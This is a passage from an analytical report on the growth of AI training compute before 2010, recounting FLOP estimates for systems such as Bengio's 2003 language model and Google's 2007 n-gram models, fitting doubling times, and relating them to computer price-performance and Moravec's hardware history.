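The largest model in the group's 2003 paper learned from about 14 million words of news from the Associated Press. It took the previous five words as input, with 100 numbers for each, and had 60 hidden units and 17,964 outputs, one per vocabulary word. The inputs were also connected directly to the outputs. That makes about 10.1 million connections, of which all but 30,000 lead to the output layer. The group made five passes through the text:

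10.1 million × 6 × 14 million × 5 ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP

The standard six operations apply even to connections from the inputs, because the network passes the error back to adjust the word vectors. Epoch AI's figure is 1.7 × 10^15, less than half of what this count gives. The same figure results from using two operations instead of six and including the 1.8 million numbers in the word vectors, so Epoch AI's estimate probably leaves out the backward pass.

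The run took about three weeks on 40 processors. Nearly all the computation was in the output layer, so Bengio's group gave each processor a share of the vocabulary, and the processors had to exchange only small amounts of data for each word. By the count above, each processor averaged 58 million FLOP per second. The 1.2 GHz Athlons could in principle do two operations per clock cycle, so utilisation was about 2.4%, close to LeNet-5's. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of likely candidates for each next word, was 109, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model.

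Epoch AI gives an even higher figure, 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP, for the group's 2000 model. This is about a thousand times higher than Sevilla and colleagues' trend line, and the first later system in the table to exceed it is from 2007. Like the speech recognisers, the neural language models were far above the trend. The 2003 model, at least, was so far above it because it was trained on many processors for weeks.

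### Google's n-gram models of 2007

By then Google was training n-gram models on far more text than any neural network could process. According to Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006), such models had usually been trained on a few billion words at most, while the company had expanded its collection to a trillion words from public web pages. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) used up to two trillion words and produced models with up to 300 billion n-grams. They used the models for machine translation, where a language model helps to choose the most natural wording.

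For this work, Epoch AI's table lists a Kneser-Ney model at 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP on 400 machines and a model using a simpler method, called Stupid Backoff, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 machines. Stupid Backoff multiplies by a fixed penalty whenever it shortens a sequence and does not make the results add up to one.

Both figures are higher than the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, the 2012 network often credited with starting the deep-learning boom. They are also about 10,000 and 19,000 times the trend line's value for 2007. If they are right, the trend line poorly describes the largest training runs before 2010.

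The running times show where the figures probably come from. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, report that Google's Kneser-Ney model took 400 machines two days for 31 billion words:

(7.7 × 10^17) ÷ (400 × 172,800 seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP per second per machine

At the same speed, 1,500 machines would perform 1.4 × 10^18 operations in 23 hours, or nearly a day. Both entries therefore appear to be the number of machines multiplied by the running time and a fixed speed per machine. That speed, 11 billion FLOP per second, is about the peak of a server with two 2.8 GHz processors that each complete two operations per cycle. The estimator seems to have assumed that the machines did arithmetic at or near full speed for the whole run.

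Dividing by the number of words shows how implausible that is. Each new word completes five n-grams, of one to five words, so updating the counts takes five additions. Finding the right counters and sorting the results takes more work. Sorting a trillion items requires about 40 comparisons per item, and Heafield and colleagues sorted their data three times. Calculating the final probabilities adds little, since their model had about one distinct n-gram per word of text and needed only a few floating-point operations for each. A thousand operations per word is a generous allowance, counting every comparison as an operation.

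| | Kneser-Ney model | Stupid Backoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Words of text | 31 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Epoch AI's figure | 7.7 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| The same, per word | 25 million | 780,000 |
| Five additions per word | 1.6 × 10^11 | 9.0 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 operations per word | 3.1 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^15 |

Twenty-five million operations per word is on the scale of a neural network, such as Bengio's Associated Press model, which used about 60 million per word in each pass. A program that counts words doesn't need that many. The figures for the two Google models also differ by a factor of 32 per word. Kneser-Ney smoothing requires extra sorting and adjustment, but not 32 times as many operations.

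Heafield and colleagues provide a more direct test. They later built a Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion words on one machine, which took 2.8 days and used 5.4 days of processor time. Google had used nearly 1,200 times as much machine time per word. Faster processors explain some of the difference, but much of it came from moving data, and a processor performs no operations while it waits for a disk or a network. Google's system wrote its intermediate results to a shared file system after every step, and Heafield and colleagues calculate that it copied the data over the network three times when one copy would have been enough.

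Training compute is defined as operations performed, and AlexNet's figure comes from counting them. There is still a case for keeping the machine-time figures as a measure of the resources Google was willing to commit, because 400 machines were occupied for two days and nobody else could use them. Those 800 machine-days far exceed the time AlexNet took, which was under a week on two graphics chips. But at a generous 1,000 operations per word, the Stupid Backoff model used about 260 times less compute than AlexNet, and the Kneser-Ney model about 15,000 times less. The Kneser-Ney model would then be slightly below the trend line for 2007, and the Stupid Backoff model about 24 times above it.

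### What the extra text achieved

More text did improve translation. Heafield and colleagues added their 126-billion-word model to a translation system from the University of Edinburgh that had used seven billion words of English. They measured the results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations:

| Translation into English from | Before | After |
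|---|---|---|
| Czech | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| French | 32.6 | 33.4 |
| Spanish | 31.8 | 32.6 |

The gain was 0.8 points for each of the three languages. This improved on the best available system, since Edinburgh's had already placed first in all three among entries restricted to the competition's own data. The gain took about 18 times as much additional text, an average of roughly 0.2 points per doubling.

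Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff, a cruder method, came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew. Google could therefore use it on about 60 times as many words for less than twice the machine time.

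## Fitting a growth rate to the whole period

Growth in training compute over this period is usually summarized as a doubling about every two years, which is the slope of a line fitted to widely scattered points. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's n-gram models used at least 10,000 times as much compute as the trend line gives for 2007, while many small networks of the 1990s lie well below the line.

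### From scattered points to a doubling time

A quantity that doubles at a steady rate traces an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. A log-linear fit therefore looks for the line

log10(C) = a + b × t

where C is a system's training compute and t its publication date in years. The slope b is the number of powers of ten that compute gains each year. The usual method, least squares, chooses a and b to make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. A doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, so

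doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ b

A slope of 0.17, for example, means a doubling every 21 months, or growth of about 48% a year.

Least-squares fitting squares each point's distance from the line, so a point far from the line has a disproportionate effect. A point near the start or end of the period also tilts the line more than one in the middle. R-squared measures the fit as the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 if every point lies on the line.

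A bootstrap shows how much the slope depends on which systems are in the data. With 19 systems, it draws 19 times at random from the full list, so some systems come up two or three times and others not at all. It then fits a line to that draw and records the doubling time. This is repeated, typically 1,000 times, and the bootstrap interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the doubling times. The interval will be wide if the slope depends on a few systems. The procedure doesn't account for systems missing from the list, and it assumes that a straight line is the right shape.

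### The published estimates

OpenAI estimated that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It gave no uncertainty interval and warned that it was hard to draw a strong conclusion from this data alone. On its chart, OpenAI labeled the line through these years "2-year doubling (Moore's Law)".

Sevilla and colleagues published three fits that bear on the period:

| Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | R-squared |
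|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 17 to 29 | 0.77 |
| All, 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 16 to 25 | 0.83 |
| Record-setting only, up to 2009 | 10 | 19.9 | 14 to 30 | 0.83 |

A record-setting system is one that used more training compute than any earlier system in the data. Sevilla and colleagues caution against relying on fits to such systems, because outliers tend to dominate those fits.

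The paper also gives the doubling time as roughly 20 months in its abstract and 18 months in its conclusion. The 20-month figure is a fair rounding of the three results. The 18-month figure probably comes from a rounded slope. A doubling time of 21.3 months corresponds to a slope of 0.17, which the paper prints as 0.2, and a slope of exactly 0.2 would give a doubling time of 18 months.

The interval in the first row covers very different amounts of growth. Over the 58 years from 1952 to 2010, doubling every 17 months multiplies compute by about two trillion, and doubling every 29 months by about 17 million. (Elsewhere the paper gives the interval for the same 19 systems as 16 to 31 months, presumably from a second run of the bootstrap.) The interval includes the Moore's law doubling time of 24 months, but it also includes 18 months, so the fit is consistent with Moore's law but isn't strong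 evidence for it.

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, a later forecast of future training runs, the researchers narrowed the interval by assuming part of the answer. They needed a long-run growth rate to which compute might one day return, and they considered the uncertainty in their own estimate too large, given how well established Moore's law is. They therefore took the geometric mean of the estimated rate and the rate for a 20-month doubling. Applied to the interval of 17 to 29 months, this gives about 18 to 24 months. This is reasonable in a forecast that expects hardware to set the pace, but citing the narrower range as evidence that training compute had followed hardware would be circular.

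### The same fit on a larger table

Epoch AI's current table has compute figures for 62 systems from before 2010, more than three times as many as the 2022 fit used. The fits to this table and the doubling times from pairs of its systems were calculated for this report.

| Systems included | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| All 62, 1950 to 2009 | 20.5 |
| Without Theseus | 21.4 |
| Without Google's two n-gram models | 21.7 |
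| Without four unusually small systems | 20.0 |
| All 62, with five doubtful figures replaced | 21.6 |
| The 11 record-setting systems from 1957 onwards | 20.4 |

The four small systems are ADALINE, the cancer-drug network of 1992, a 1994 network called JPMAX and a graph neural network from 2008. The five replacements are the recounted figures for the 1989 zip-code network, LSTM, Bengio's Associated Press model and Google's two models. The figures for Google's models assume a generous 1,000 operations per word.

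Even a very large error in one system's compute figure barely changes the average growth rate, because compute grew by roughly ten orders of magnitude over half a century. Dividing LSTM's figure by 1,000, for example, lengthens the doubling time only from 20.5 to 20.7 months. Theseus has about four times the average system's influence on the slope, because it is the earliest point and lies far below the rest, but leaving it out changes the doubling time by less than a month.

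The line is, however, a poor guide to how much compute any particular system used. R-squared for all 62 systems is 0.69, and a typical system is above or below the line by a factor of about 70. At the fitted rate, compute takes ten years to grow that much.

### A plateau and a jump

The doubling time between two individual systems depends heavily on the choice of systems:

| From | To | Growth in compute | Doubling time |
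|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | Bengio's language model, 2000 | 15 million times | 21 months |
| Simulated perceptron, 1960 | NETtalk, 1987 | 39 times | 62 months |
| *Nature* backpropagation experiments, 1986 | TD-Gammon, 1992 | 27,000 times | 5 months |
| TD-Gammon, 1992 | Deep belief networks trained on graphics chips, 2009 | 56 times | 35 months |

The pair in the first row, 41 years apart, gives almost exactly the published rate, but hardly any of the growth between them came in the first 27 years. Among systems with a compute figure, the simulated perceptron's 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP remained the record from March 1960 until June 1987. At a doubling every 21.3 months, the record would have grown 40,000-fold in that time. Growth then sped up sharply, and the rate between 1986 and 1992 is similar to the doubling every 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for the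 deep-learning years after 2010.

A straight line can fit a plateau followed by a jump because least squares balances distances above the line against distances below it. The line through all 62 systems passes through about 5 × 10^5 FLOP in March 1960, and the simulated perceptron is a factor of 1,400 above it. By October 1986 the line reaches 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP, but the *Nature* experiments used slightly less compute than the perceptron, putting them a factor of 36 below the line. In May 1992 TD-Gammon is a factor of 78 above it. The slope is close to the overall average growth rate, although compute did not grow at that rate in any of these stretches.

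R-squared does not reveal this. For the 11 record-setting systems it is 0.85, higher than for the full set of 62, even though the series includes a 27-year gap in which no system set a record. Any series that ends far above where it started will have a high R-squared.

Splitting the data at the start of 1987 shows that growth sped up across all systems, large and small. The doubling time is about 62 months for the 14 systems from 1957 to 1986 and about 15 months for the 47 from 1987 to 2009. Standard 95% intervals are wide for both groups. The early interval runs from a slight decline to a doubling every 26 months, and the later one runs from about 11 to 21 months, which excludes Moore's law's two-year doubling time. Replacing the five doubtful figures lengthens the later doubling time only to 16 months.

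Theseus affects the early-period fit much more than the overall fit. Adding it to the 14 systems shortens the doubling time from 62 months to 36, so nearly half of the apparent slowness depends on whether the walls of its maze are counted as operations.

### How firm the plateau is

The high figures at the start of the plateau, for Samuel's program and the simulated perceptron, seem to be based on machine time, while the figures for the 1980s match counts of the arithmetic operations in the networks. Mixing the two methods makes growth look slower than it was.

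Counting only the weighted sums in Samuel's program lowers its compute from 4.3 × 10^8 to about 1.0 × 10^8 FLOP. The *Nature* experiments of 1986 used nearly seven times the lower figure, which is still only one doubling every ten years. The doubling time is 36 months if growth is measured from the Mark I perceptron of 1957 (6.9 × 10^5 FLOP) to 1986. Both rates are slower than Moore's law, but how much slower depends on which early machine is taken as representative of its time.

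Missing systems could also shorten the plateau. Samuel's 1967 learning run used about 2.6 × 10^9 operations by the machine-time method, which would have set a record 20 years before NETtalk. Including it would not make growth over the whole period look much faster, since NETtalk used only 11 times as much.

The growth rate after TD-Gammon is uncertain for a different reason. The 35-month doubling time is measured from a system that used far more compute than its contemporaries to one that used an ordinary amount. Fitting a line to all 35 systems from TD-Gammon to the end of 2009 gives a doubling time of about 14 months. Measuring from TD-Gammon to Bengio's 2000 model, which was also far above the trend, gives 12 months. The doubling time from 1986 to TD-Gammon depends on TD-Gammon's date, and rises from 5 months to about 7 if the compute figure is for the version Tesauro described in 1995.

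Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tests for a change of pace by fitting a single line, a line that bends and a line with a jump, then comparing them with the Bayesian information criterion. This score favors a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter, because a more flexible model always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

A single line fitted to the 62 early systems scores about five points better than one with a break at the start of 1987. Without Theseus the difference shrinks to one point, which is practically a tie. A break in late 2000 scores about as well as one in 1987. The systems are too scattered for this kind of test to confirm or date the jump. The case for a plateau therefore depends mainly on a handful of figures for the record-setting systems.

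Because training compute grew so much faster after 2010 than before, Epoch AI suggests it may have been accelerating smoothly all along. The early systems are also compatible with this pattern. The doubling time was 62 months up to 1986 and 15 months from 1987 to 2009, and it has been under six months since.

### Noise that fades and noise that lasts

A straight-line fit assumes that compute scatters around a fixed path and that a deviation in one year has no effect on later years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), a study of how the costs of technologies fall, argues for a different model, the random walk with drift:

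log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + noise

In a random walk, shocks have permanent effects. If costs fall unusually fast one year, the next year's change starts from the lower level, and costs do not tend to return to their old path. Because shocks accumulate, forecasts further ahead are less certain, even if the drift is known exactly.

For a random walk sampled at regular intervals, with ordinary random noise, the best estimate of the drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them. The values in between don't affect the estimate, so the end points matter even more than in a straight-line fit. From the Mark I perceptron to Bengio's 2000 model, the record doubled every 16 months on average. If the period starts three years later, with the simulated perceptron, the average doubling time is 21 months.

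Neither model fits training compute perfectly. ADALINE's very small compute in 1960 did not limit the next system, which different people built for a different problem. But the machines and methods available to researchers did carry over from year to year. Backpropagation remained available after 1986, and nothing suggests that a slower-than-average decade would have followed and returned compute to an earlier trend line. The average doubling time of 21 months describes total growth between the 1950s and 2009, and does not imply that compute tended to return to a 21-month trend.

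### How the choice of systems affects the rate

Extending the period by two years shortened Sevilla and colleagues' doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months. Those two years added seven systems to the original 19, so they supplied more than a quarter of the data for a 60-year period. Sevilla and colleagues start the deep-learning era in 2010, partly because training on graphics chips was already common by then, but say that starting it in 2012 would hardly change their results. The average rate does hardly change, but the later boundary moves some of the fast growth into the slow era.

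Choosing different end points can give almost any growth rate. Compute doubled every 12 months between ADALINE and Google's larger n-gram model, using the table's figure for the latter, but only every 42 years between the simulated perceptron and the 2008 graph neural network.

Removing outliers could have little effect on the early years. Sevilla and colleagues dropped a system if its compute was more than two standard deviations below the average of systems published within a year and a half of it. With 19 systems over 58 years, or one every three years, many early systems had few or no neighbours in that window. The dropped systems were often from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek, and date from after 2010. When data is sparse, the rule's result can depend on whether the average includes the system being tested. ADALINE has three neighbours in Epoch AI's table, all with at least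 4 × 10^8 FLOP. It is an extreme outlier measured against those three alone, but if the average includes ADALINE itself, it is only 1.5 standard deviations below and stays in.

The effect of selecting famous systems is harder to test, because the obscure ones have no compute figures. Sevilla and colleagues reason that adding less-cited papers evenly across the decades would lower the whole fitted line without changing its slope, since such papers usually describe experiments that used less compute. They expect a fuller search to lengthen the doubling time slightly, but only because it would find mostly recent papers.

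Epoch AI's larger table provides a partial check on this estimate. Excluding Theseus, its 61 systems give a doubling time of 21.4 months, against 21.3 for the original 19. However, the newer table grew out of the older one, and Epoch AI still takes its early entries mainly from textbooks and reviews. The agreement therefore shows that adding more systems of the same kind barely changes the estimate, but not whether adding systems missing from textbooks would change it.

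Sevilla and colleagues also say that their preference for notable systems, which tend to be large and recent, makes their doubling times longer. For the years before 2010, the opposite seems more likely, because extra high-compute systems at the recent end raise that end of the fitted line and make growth look faster. Their claim makes more sense for the years after 2015, when, by their findings, training compute grew more slowly for the largest systems than for the rest.

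The reasons systems became famous may also have changed. Researchers remember ADALINE for its learning rule, and it would be just as famous if it had used a thousand times more compute. By the 2000s, a system could become well known for getting the best score on a standard test, and more compute often helped. If fame did come to depend more on compute, the later entries are more skewed toward high-compute systems than the early ones, and the fitted growth rate is somewhat too high. The table has too few early systems to measure this effect.

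Sevilla and colleagues addressed the worry about plain mistakes more practically, by publishing the reasoning behind each estimate next to the figure so that others could check it. By the time of the paper they had received few corrections, which could mean that the estimates contained few mistakes or that few people had checked them. Epoch AI's table still includes the zip-code network's figure, which is 23 times too high.

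### Whether the AI winters left a mark

AI funding has gone through several slumps, known as AI winters. Historians usually place one in the mid to late 1970s and another in the late 1980s and early 1990s. OpenAI concluded that the winters and the periods of excitement between them had only a small effect on the compute used to train models.

OpenAI's chart has no system between the perceptron of 1959 and NETtalk in 1987, a gap that covers the 1970s and the entire first AI winter. The data therefore cannot show whether training compute rose steadily over that period or stood still for 25 years and then jumped. A line through the two points would look the same in either case.

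The average growth rate between the perceptron and NETtalk depends on which perceptron figure OpenAI used. If the point lies near 7 × 10^5 FLOP, as the scale of the chart suggests, compute doubled every 22 months, and the AI winter seems to have made no difference. If OpenAI used the 1960 simulations, at 7.2 × 10^8 FLOP, the result would be the 62-month doubling time of the plateau.

Epoch AI's table is little help for the same years. It has no compute figure from November 1966 to September 1975, and the first system after the gap, the Cognitron, used about a twentieth of the compute of the last one before it, a speaker-verification system. The number of entries may be more informative, with 10 systems from the 1960s, 2 from the 1970s and 20 from the 1980s. A funding slump could well explain the low count for the 1970s, since laboratories short of money may run fewer experiments without making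 each one smaller. But the count could also reflect the interests of textbook authors.

Better evidence comes from the machines that AI researchers used. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI had "marked time" for 30 years. By his estimate, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, which is a doubling every 22 months, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). The leading AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of their day, but those of the 1970s made do with ageing machines after military support fell.

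Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, attributes the flat line to declining funding and to the remaining money being spread over a growing number of cheaper computers. If he is right, the years of low funding did limit the computing available to AI. OpenAI recommends his article in a footnote as a vivid account of computing in AI during this period, but does not mention that it conflicts with the claim about winters.

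Moravec probably overstates how flat the line was. He credits the IBM 704 with "a good fraction of a MIPS", but Samuel's timings show it executing about 39,000 instructions per second, or 0.04 MIPS. Going from there to 1 MIPS over 30 years is a 25-fold increase, or a doubling every six and a half years. That is close to the 62-month doubling time for training compute up to 1986, and far slower than the growth of hardware in general.

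The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec compares the supercomputers of AI's pioneers in 1960 with the typical AI workstation of 1990, and asked whether the median researcher's computer drove progress. The objection matters for compute records because they depend on the best-equipped teams. Carnegie Mellon's Warp performed about 70 million FLOP per second on neural networks in 1988, when a typical workstation ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec names chess, oil exploration and intelligence work as fields that kept access to the largest machines. Learning systems for oil exploration and intelligence work would probably have gone unpublished.

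The later winter fits OpenAI's claim better. It began around 1987, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Training compute grew faster over the next five years than at any other time before 2010. Neural networks had a new training method and did not depend on the expert-systems business. According to Moravec, the computing power available to individual AI programs doubled every year after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

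## Why growth stayed near the pace of hardware

Training compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys, or price-performance. If laboratories had spent the same amount on every run, training compute would have grown exactly as fast as price-performance. Fixed budgets are part of the usual explanation for growth before 2010, and researchers can test that explanation using price records for old computers.

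### Subtracting the price of computing

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, as long as the rates are logarithmic:

growth in spending = growth in training compute - growth in price-performance

A logarithmic rate is the yearly increase in a quantity's natural logarithm, and 0.693 divided by the rate gives the doubling time in years. Training compute that doubles every 21.3 months grows 48% a year, which is a logarithmic rate of 39%.

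*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the prices and speeds of more than 200 calculating devices, from adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. At those rates, the amount of computation a dollar could buy doubled about every 22 months in the first period and every 13 months in the second. The rate varied a lot between decades, from 22% a year between 1975 and 1985 to 74% a year between 1985 and 1995.

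The next table subtracts Nordhaus's rates from the fitted growth in training compute. His last rate, 61% a year, is assumed to have continued from 2006 to 2009. All rates are logarithmic, and the last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Period | Training compute | Price-performance | Spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | +39% | +48% | -9% |
| 1957 to 1986 | +13% | +36% | -22% |
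| 1987 to 2009 | +55% | +65% | -10% |

By this measure, budgets were not fixed. A laboratory with a constant budget could have doubled its training compute every 17 months. Instead, spending per run fell by about 9% a year after inflation, or roughly 150-fold over the whole period. (The two shorter periods imply an even larger fall, because separate lines leave out the jump in compute between them.)

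The evidence that spending per run fell is stronger for the years before 1987. In that period, even the fastest growth in training compute within the 95% interval, a doubling every 26 months, was slower than the growth in price-performance. After 1987, the interval runs from 40% to 76% growth a year, so spending per run could have stayed flat or risen.

The result also depends on the price index. The US government's index for computers and peripherals fell by only 19% a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus found a decline of 51% a year over almost the same period. Two academic studies of personal computers in the 1990s found annual declines of 37% and 38%. If the government's rate applied to the whole period, spending per run would have risen by 20% a year.

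Nordhaus's index is better for this purpose because it tracks the cost of completing a set task, which is closer to what a training run needs than the computer components and features tracked by the government's index. He gives the example of an $809 Dell computer from late 2005 that contained a $218 processor. Much of the rest of the price went to items such as disk drives, ports and software, which do no arithmetic.

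Training compute grew more slowly than the amount of computing a dollar could buy, so spending fell. Comparing training compute with Moore's law obscures this fall, because transistor density also grew more slowly than price-performance. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the growth in transistors per logic chip as 34% a year from 1971 to 2000, a doubling about every two years, and training compute grew at nearly that rate.

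### Getting time on an IBM 704

In the late 1950s, few researchers could use a large computer. *IBM 704* (1961), part of a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, lists about 65 sites with a 704, the machine that Samuel and Rosenblatt used. Most belonged to the armed forces, government agencies, aircraft makers and other large companies. Only four were general computing centres on university campuses: Ohio State, Michigan, Berkeley and a Texas engineering station that also taught students.

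Samuel and Rosenblatt both worked for organisations on the list. Samuel worked at IBM, which had four sites. Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, which used its 704 to simulate military systems, solve scientific problems and process data. Both organisations had computers for other work, so neither had to buy one to train a learning program.

MIT relied on IBM for free computer time. According to MIT (1957), IBM supplied a 704 worth $2,742,000 rent-free and kept a third of each day for maintenance, training and its own projects. MIT's staff and students had eight hours a day, and more than two dozen other New England colleges shared the remaining eight. MIT (1960) reported that more than 2,000 people had learned to use the computer by September 1960. Divided among them, 16 hours a day since June 1957 comes to less than ten hours each, about as long as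 one of Samuel's learning runs.

Nordhaus charges 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, so an hour of computer time costs one ten-thousandth of the machine's purchase price. By this estimate, an hour on MIT's 704 would have cost $274 before wages and electricity, and Samuel's ten hours about $2,700.

The estimate from rental charges is lower. BRL lists a large IBM system, apparently the slightly older 702, at $34,190 a month, with second and third shifts at half price. According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Rental Practice*, IBM's monthly rent covered one shift, or 176 hours. The rate was therefore about $194 an hour for the first shift and $97 for the others, and Samuel's run would have cost between about $1,000 and $2,000. In 2020 dollars, the estimates from rent and purchase price range from roughly $9,000 to $24,000.

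IBM presumably did not charge Samuel for machine time, but his paper shows that he treated it as scarce. He wrote that searching too many moves ahead would make a game "unduly costly in terms of machine time". He also gave machine time as the reason for not collecting the much larger store of positions that rote learning needed. The program could play six people at once, the number Samuel had found most convenient, so that the computer was not idle while one opponent thought.

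### The length and cost of later runs

The table below lists the main runs with a known or inferable running time. The costs use Nordhaus's rule and are in 2020 dollars.

| System | Machine | Number used | Running time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | IBM 704 | 1 | 10 hours | $24,000 |
| Simulated perceptron, 1960 | IBM 704 | 1 | 5 to 17 hours | $12,000 to $40,000 |
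| Samuel's signature tables, 1967 | Probably IBM 7094 | 1 | 10 hours | |
| NETtalk, 1987 | VAX-11/780 | 1 | 2.7 days | $1,500 |
| Early road network, 1988 | Warp | 1, with 10 processors | 3.5 hours | $270 |
| Zip-code network, 1989 | Sun-4/260 | 1 | 3 days | |
| TD-Gammon's first network, 1992 | IBM RS/6000 | 1 | 2 weeks | $900 |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | Silicon Graphics server | 1 processor | 2 to 3 days | |
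| Bengio's Associated Press model, 2003 | Athlon computers | 40 processors | 3 weeks | $2,800 |
| Google's Kneser-Ney model, 2007 | Servers | 400 | 2 days | $6,000 |
| Google's Stupid Backoff model, 2007 | Servers | 1,500 | 1 day | $11,000 |
| Belief networks, 2009 | Graphics card | 1 | 1 hour | $0.07 |

The perceptron's running time is inferred from its compute figure, and NETtalk's from the program's measured speed. Moravec gives the VAX's price as $100,000, and the Warp cost $350,000. The other prices are rough assumptions: $15,000 for the RS/6000, $1,000 for each Athlon processor and its share of a computer, and $2,500 for a Google server.

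The last row is for a set of layered neural networks that Stanford researchers trained on graphics cards. Epoch AI gives their training compute as 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP. An Nvidia GTX 280, a card of the time, had a peak of 933 billion FLOP per second and would do that much computation in just under an hour at 33% utilisation. The card cost about $650 at its 2008 launch, so the hour would have cost about six cents. Including the rest of the computer might triple that.

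These figures agree with the fall in spending implied by the price index, at least up to the early 1990s. Google's larger model cost about 150,000 times as much as the Stanford networks trained two years later, so an average budget for the late 2000s would not describe either. The figures exclude researchers' salaries, which would have been much larger than the computing costs for most of the runs after 1986.

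Comparing Samuel's program with NETtalk also shows why a price index can overstate what researchers got for their money. NETtalk used 65 times as many operations at about a sixteenth of the cost, so operations per dollar had grown roughly a thousandfold. By Nordhaus's rates, price-performance grew more than 18,000-fold between 1959 and 1987, but only about 740-fold by 1977, when the VAX-11/780 went on sale. A laboratory using a ten-year-old computer did not benefit from the fall in prices since then.

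### Faster machines, longer runs or more of them

The hardware-time method divides the growth differently, into the number of processors, the running time and the speed that each processor actually achieved. Two pairs of runs are well enough documented to separate the factors:

| Growth in | Samuel's program to TD-Gammon's first network | TD-Gammon's first network to Bengio's 2003 model |
|---|---|---|
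| Number of processors | 1 | 40 |
| Running time | 34 | 1.5 |
| Speed achieved per processor | 280 | 17 |
| Training compute | 9,500 | 1,000 |

The comparison uses the operation counts for TD-Gammon (4.1 × 10^12 FLOP) and Bengio's model (4.2 × 10^15 FLOP) instead of the figures in Epoch AI's table.

From 1959 to 1992, the speed achieved doubled only about every four years. Longer running time contributed more than a third of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tesauro could leave a workstation running for two weeks, whereas two weeks on a 704 would have cost about $92,000 in 1959. At MIT, the same run would have used up the institute's entire share of the machine for six weeks.

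From 1992 to 2003, using more processors contributed more to growth than using faster ones. The peak speed of a processor rose about fiftyfold, but Bengio's program used a smaller share of that peak than Tesauro's had, so the actual speed per processor rose only 17-fold. On a single processor, Bengio's run would have taken more than two years.

Faster processors explain only part of the growth in training compute over these two stretches. Gains in the speed achieved per processor multiplied it by about 4,800, while longer runs and additional processors together multiplied it by about 2,000.

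### Moravec's account

Moravec traces the long standstill at about 1 MIPS to the kind of computer that AI researchers bought. As computing got cheaper, they bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. He gives typical machines and prices for each stage:

| Period | Machine | Price | Speed, in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a supercomputer in 1998 | "A good fraction" of 1 |
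| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | "A good fraction" of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Not given | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Some of the early entries are loose. The 704 ran at only about 0.04 MIPS, and a basic PDP-1 sold for about $120,000, far less than a few million. But his overall account fits the price records. At the price of MIT's machine, 1 MIPS would have cost about $70 million in 1957, compared with $1,000 in 1990. After inflation, that is an improvement of roughly 300,000 times, and Nordhaus's rates give 400,000 for the same years. (The two are not fully independent, since one of Nordhaus's measures of performance is Moravec's own formula.)

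Nearly all of this improvement went into lower prices. The price of the machine fell about 2,700-fold, while its speed rose about 25-fold. In the identity, spending fell almost as fast as price-performance rose, so their product grew slowly.

The standstill in hardware that Moravec described, from 1960 to 1990, also roughly matches the plateau in training compute. But NETtalk ended the plateau in 1987, on a VAX of about 1 MIPS, three years before the hardware standstill ended.

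Moravec's measure also leaves out how long a researcher could use the machine. Twenty people sharing a 1-MIPS computer equally would each get little more than an hour a day. Giving each of them their own workstation would increase their available compute twentyfold, even if each machine still ran at 1 MIPS. Moravec mentions that researchers enjoyed avoiding the delays of shared machines. His flat line therefore probably understates how much an individual could compute by the late 1980s.

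According to Moravec, there was no reason after 1990 to buy anything slower than the cheapest personal computers, so researchers finally benefited from faster hardware. This helps explain why spending per run in the price-performance table falls more slowly after 1987 than before. Faster hardware alone does not explain the large runs of the following decade, because Bengio's group also needed 40 processors.

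### Money, access or patience

OpenAI says the two-year doubling probably reflected both how much compute it was possible to use and how much researchers were willing to spend on larger experiments. It does not estimate how much each factor mattered. The explanation is hard to fault because it covers both hardware and money, but without separate measurements of each, it would fit almost any growth rate.

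Money mattered in the 1950s, when an hour of computing cost more than many people earned in a week, but by the 1990s it cannot have been the main limit on a typical run. The machine time to train TD-Gammon's first network cost about $500 in 1992 dollars, and for the Stanford networks of 2009 it cost a few cents. A group could have spent ten times as much on either without needing a large grant.

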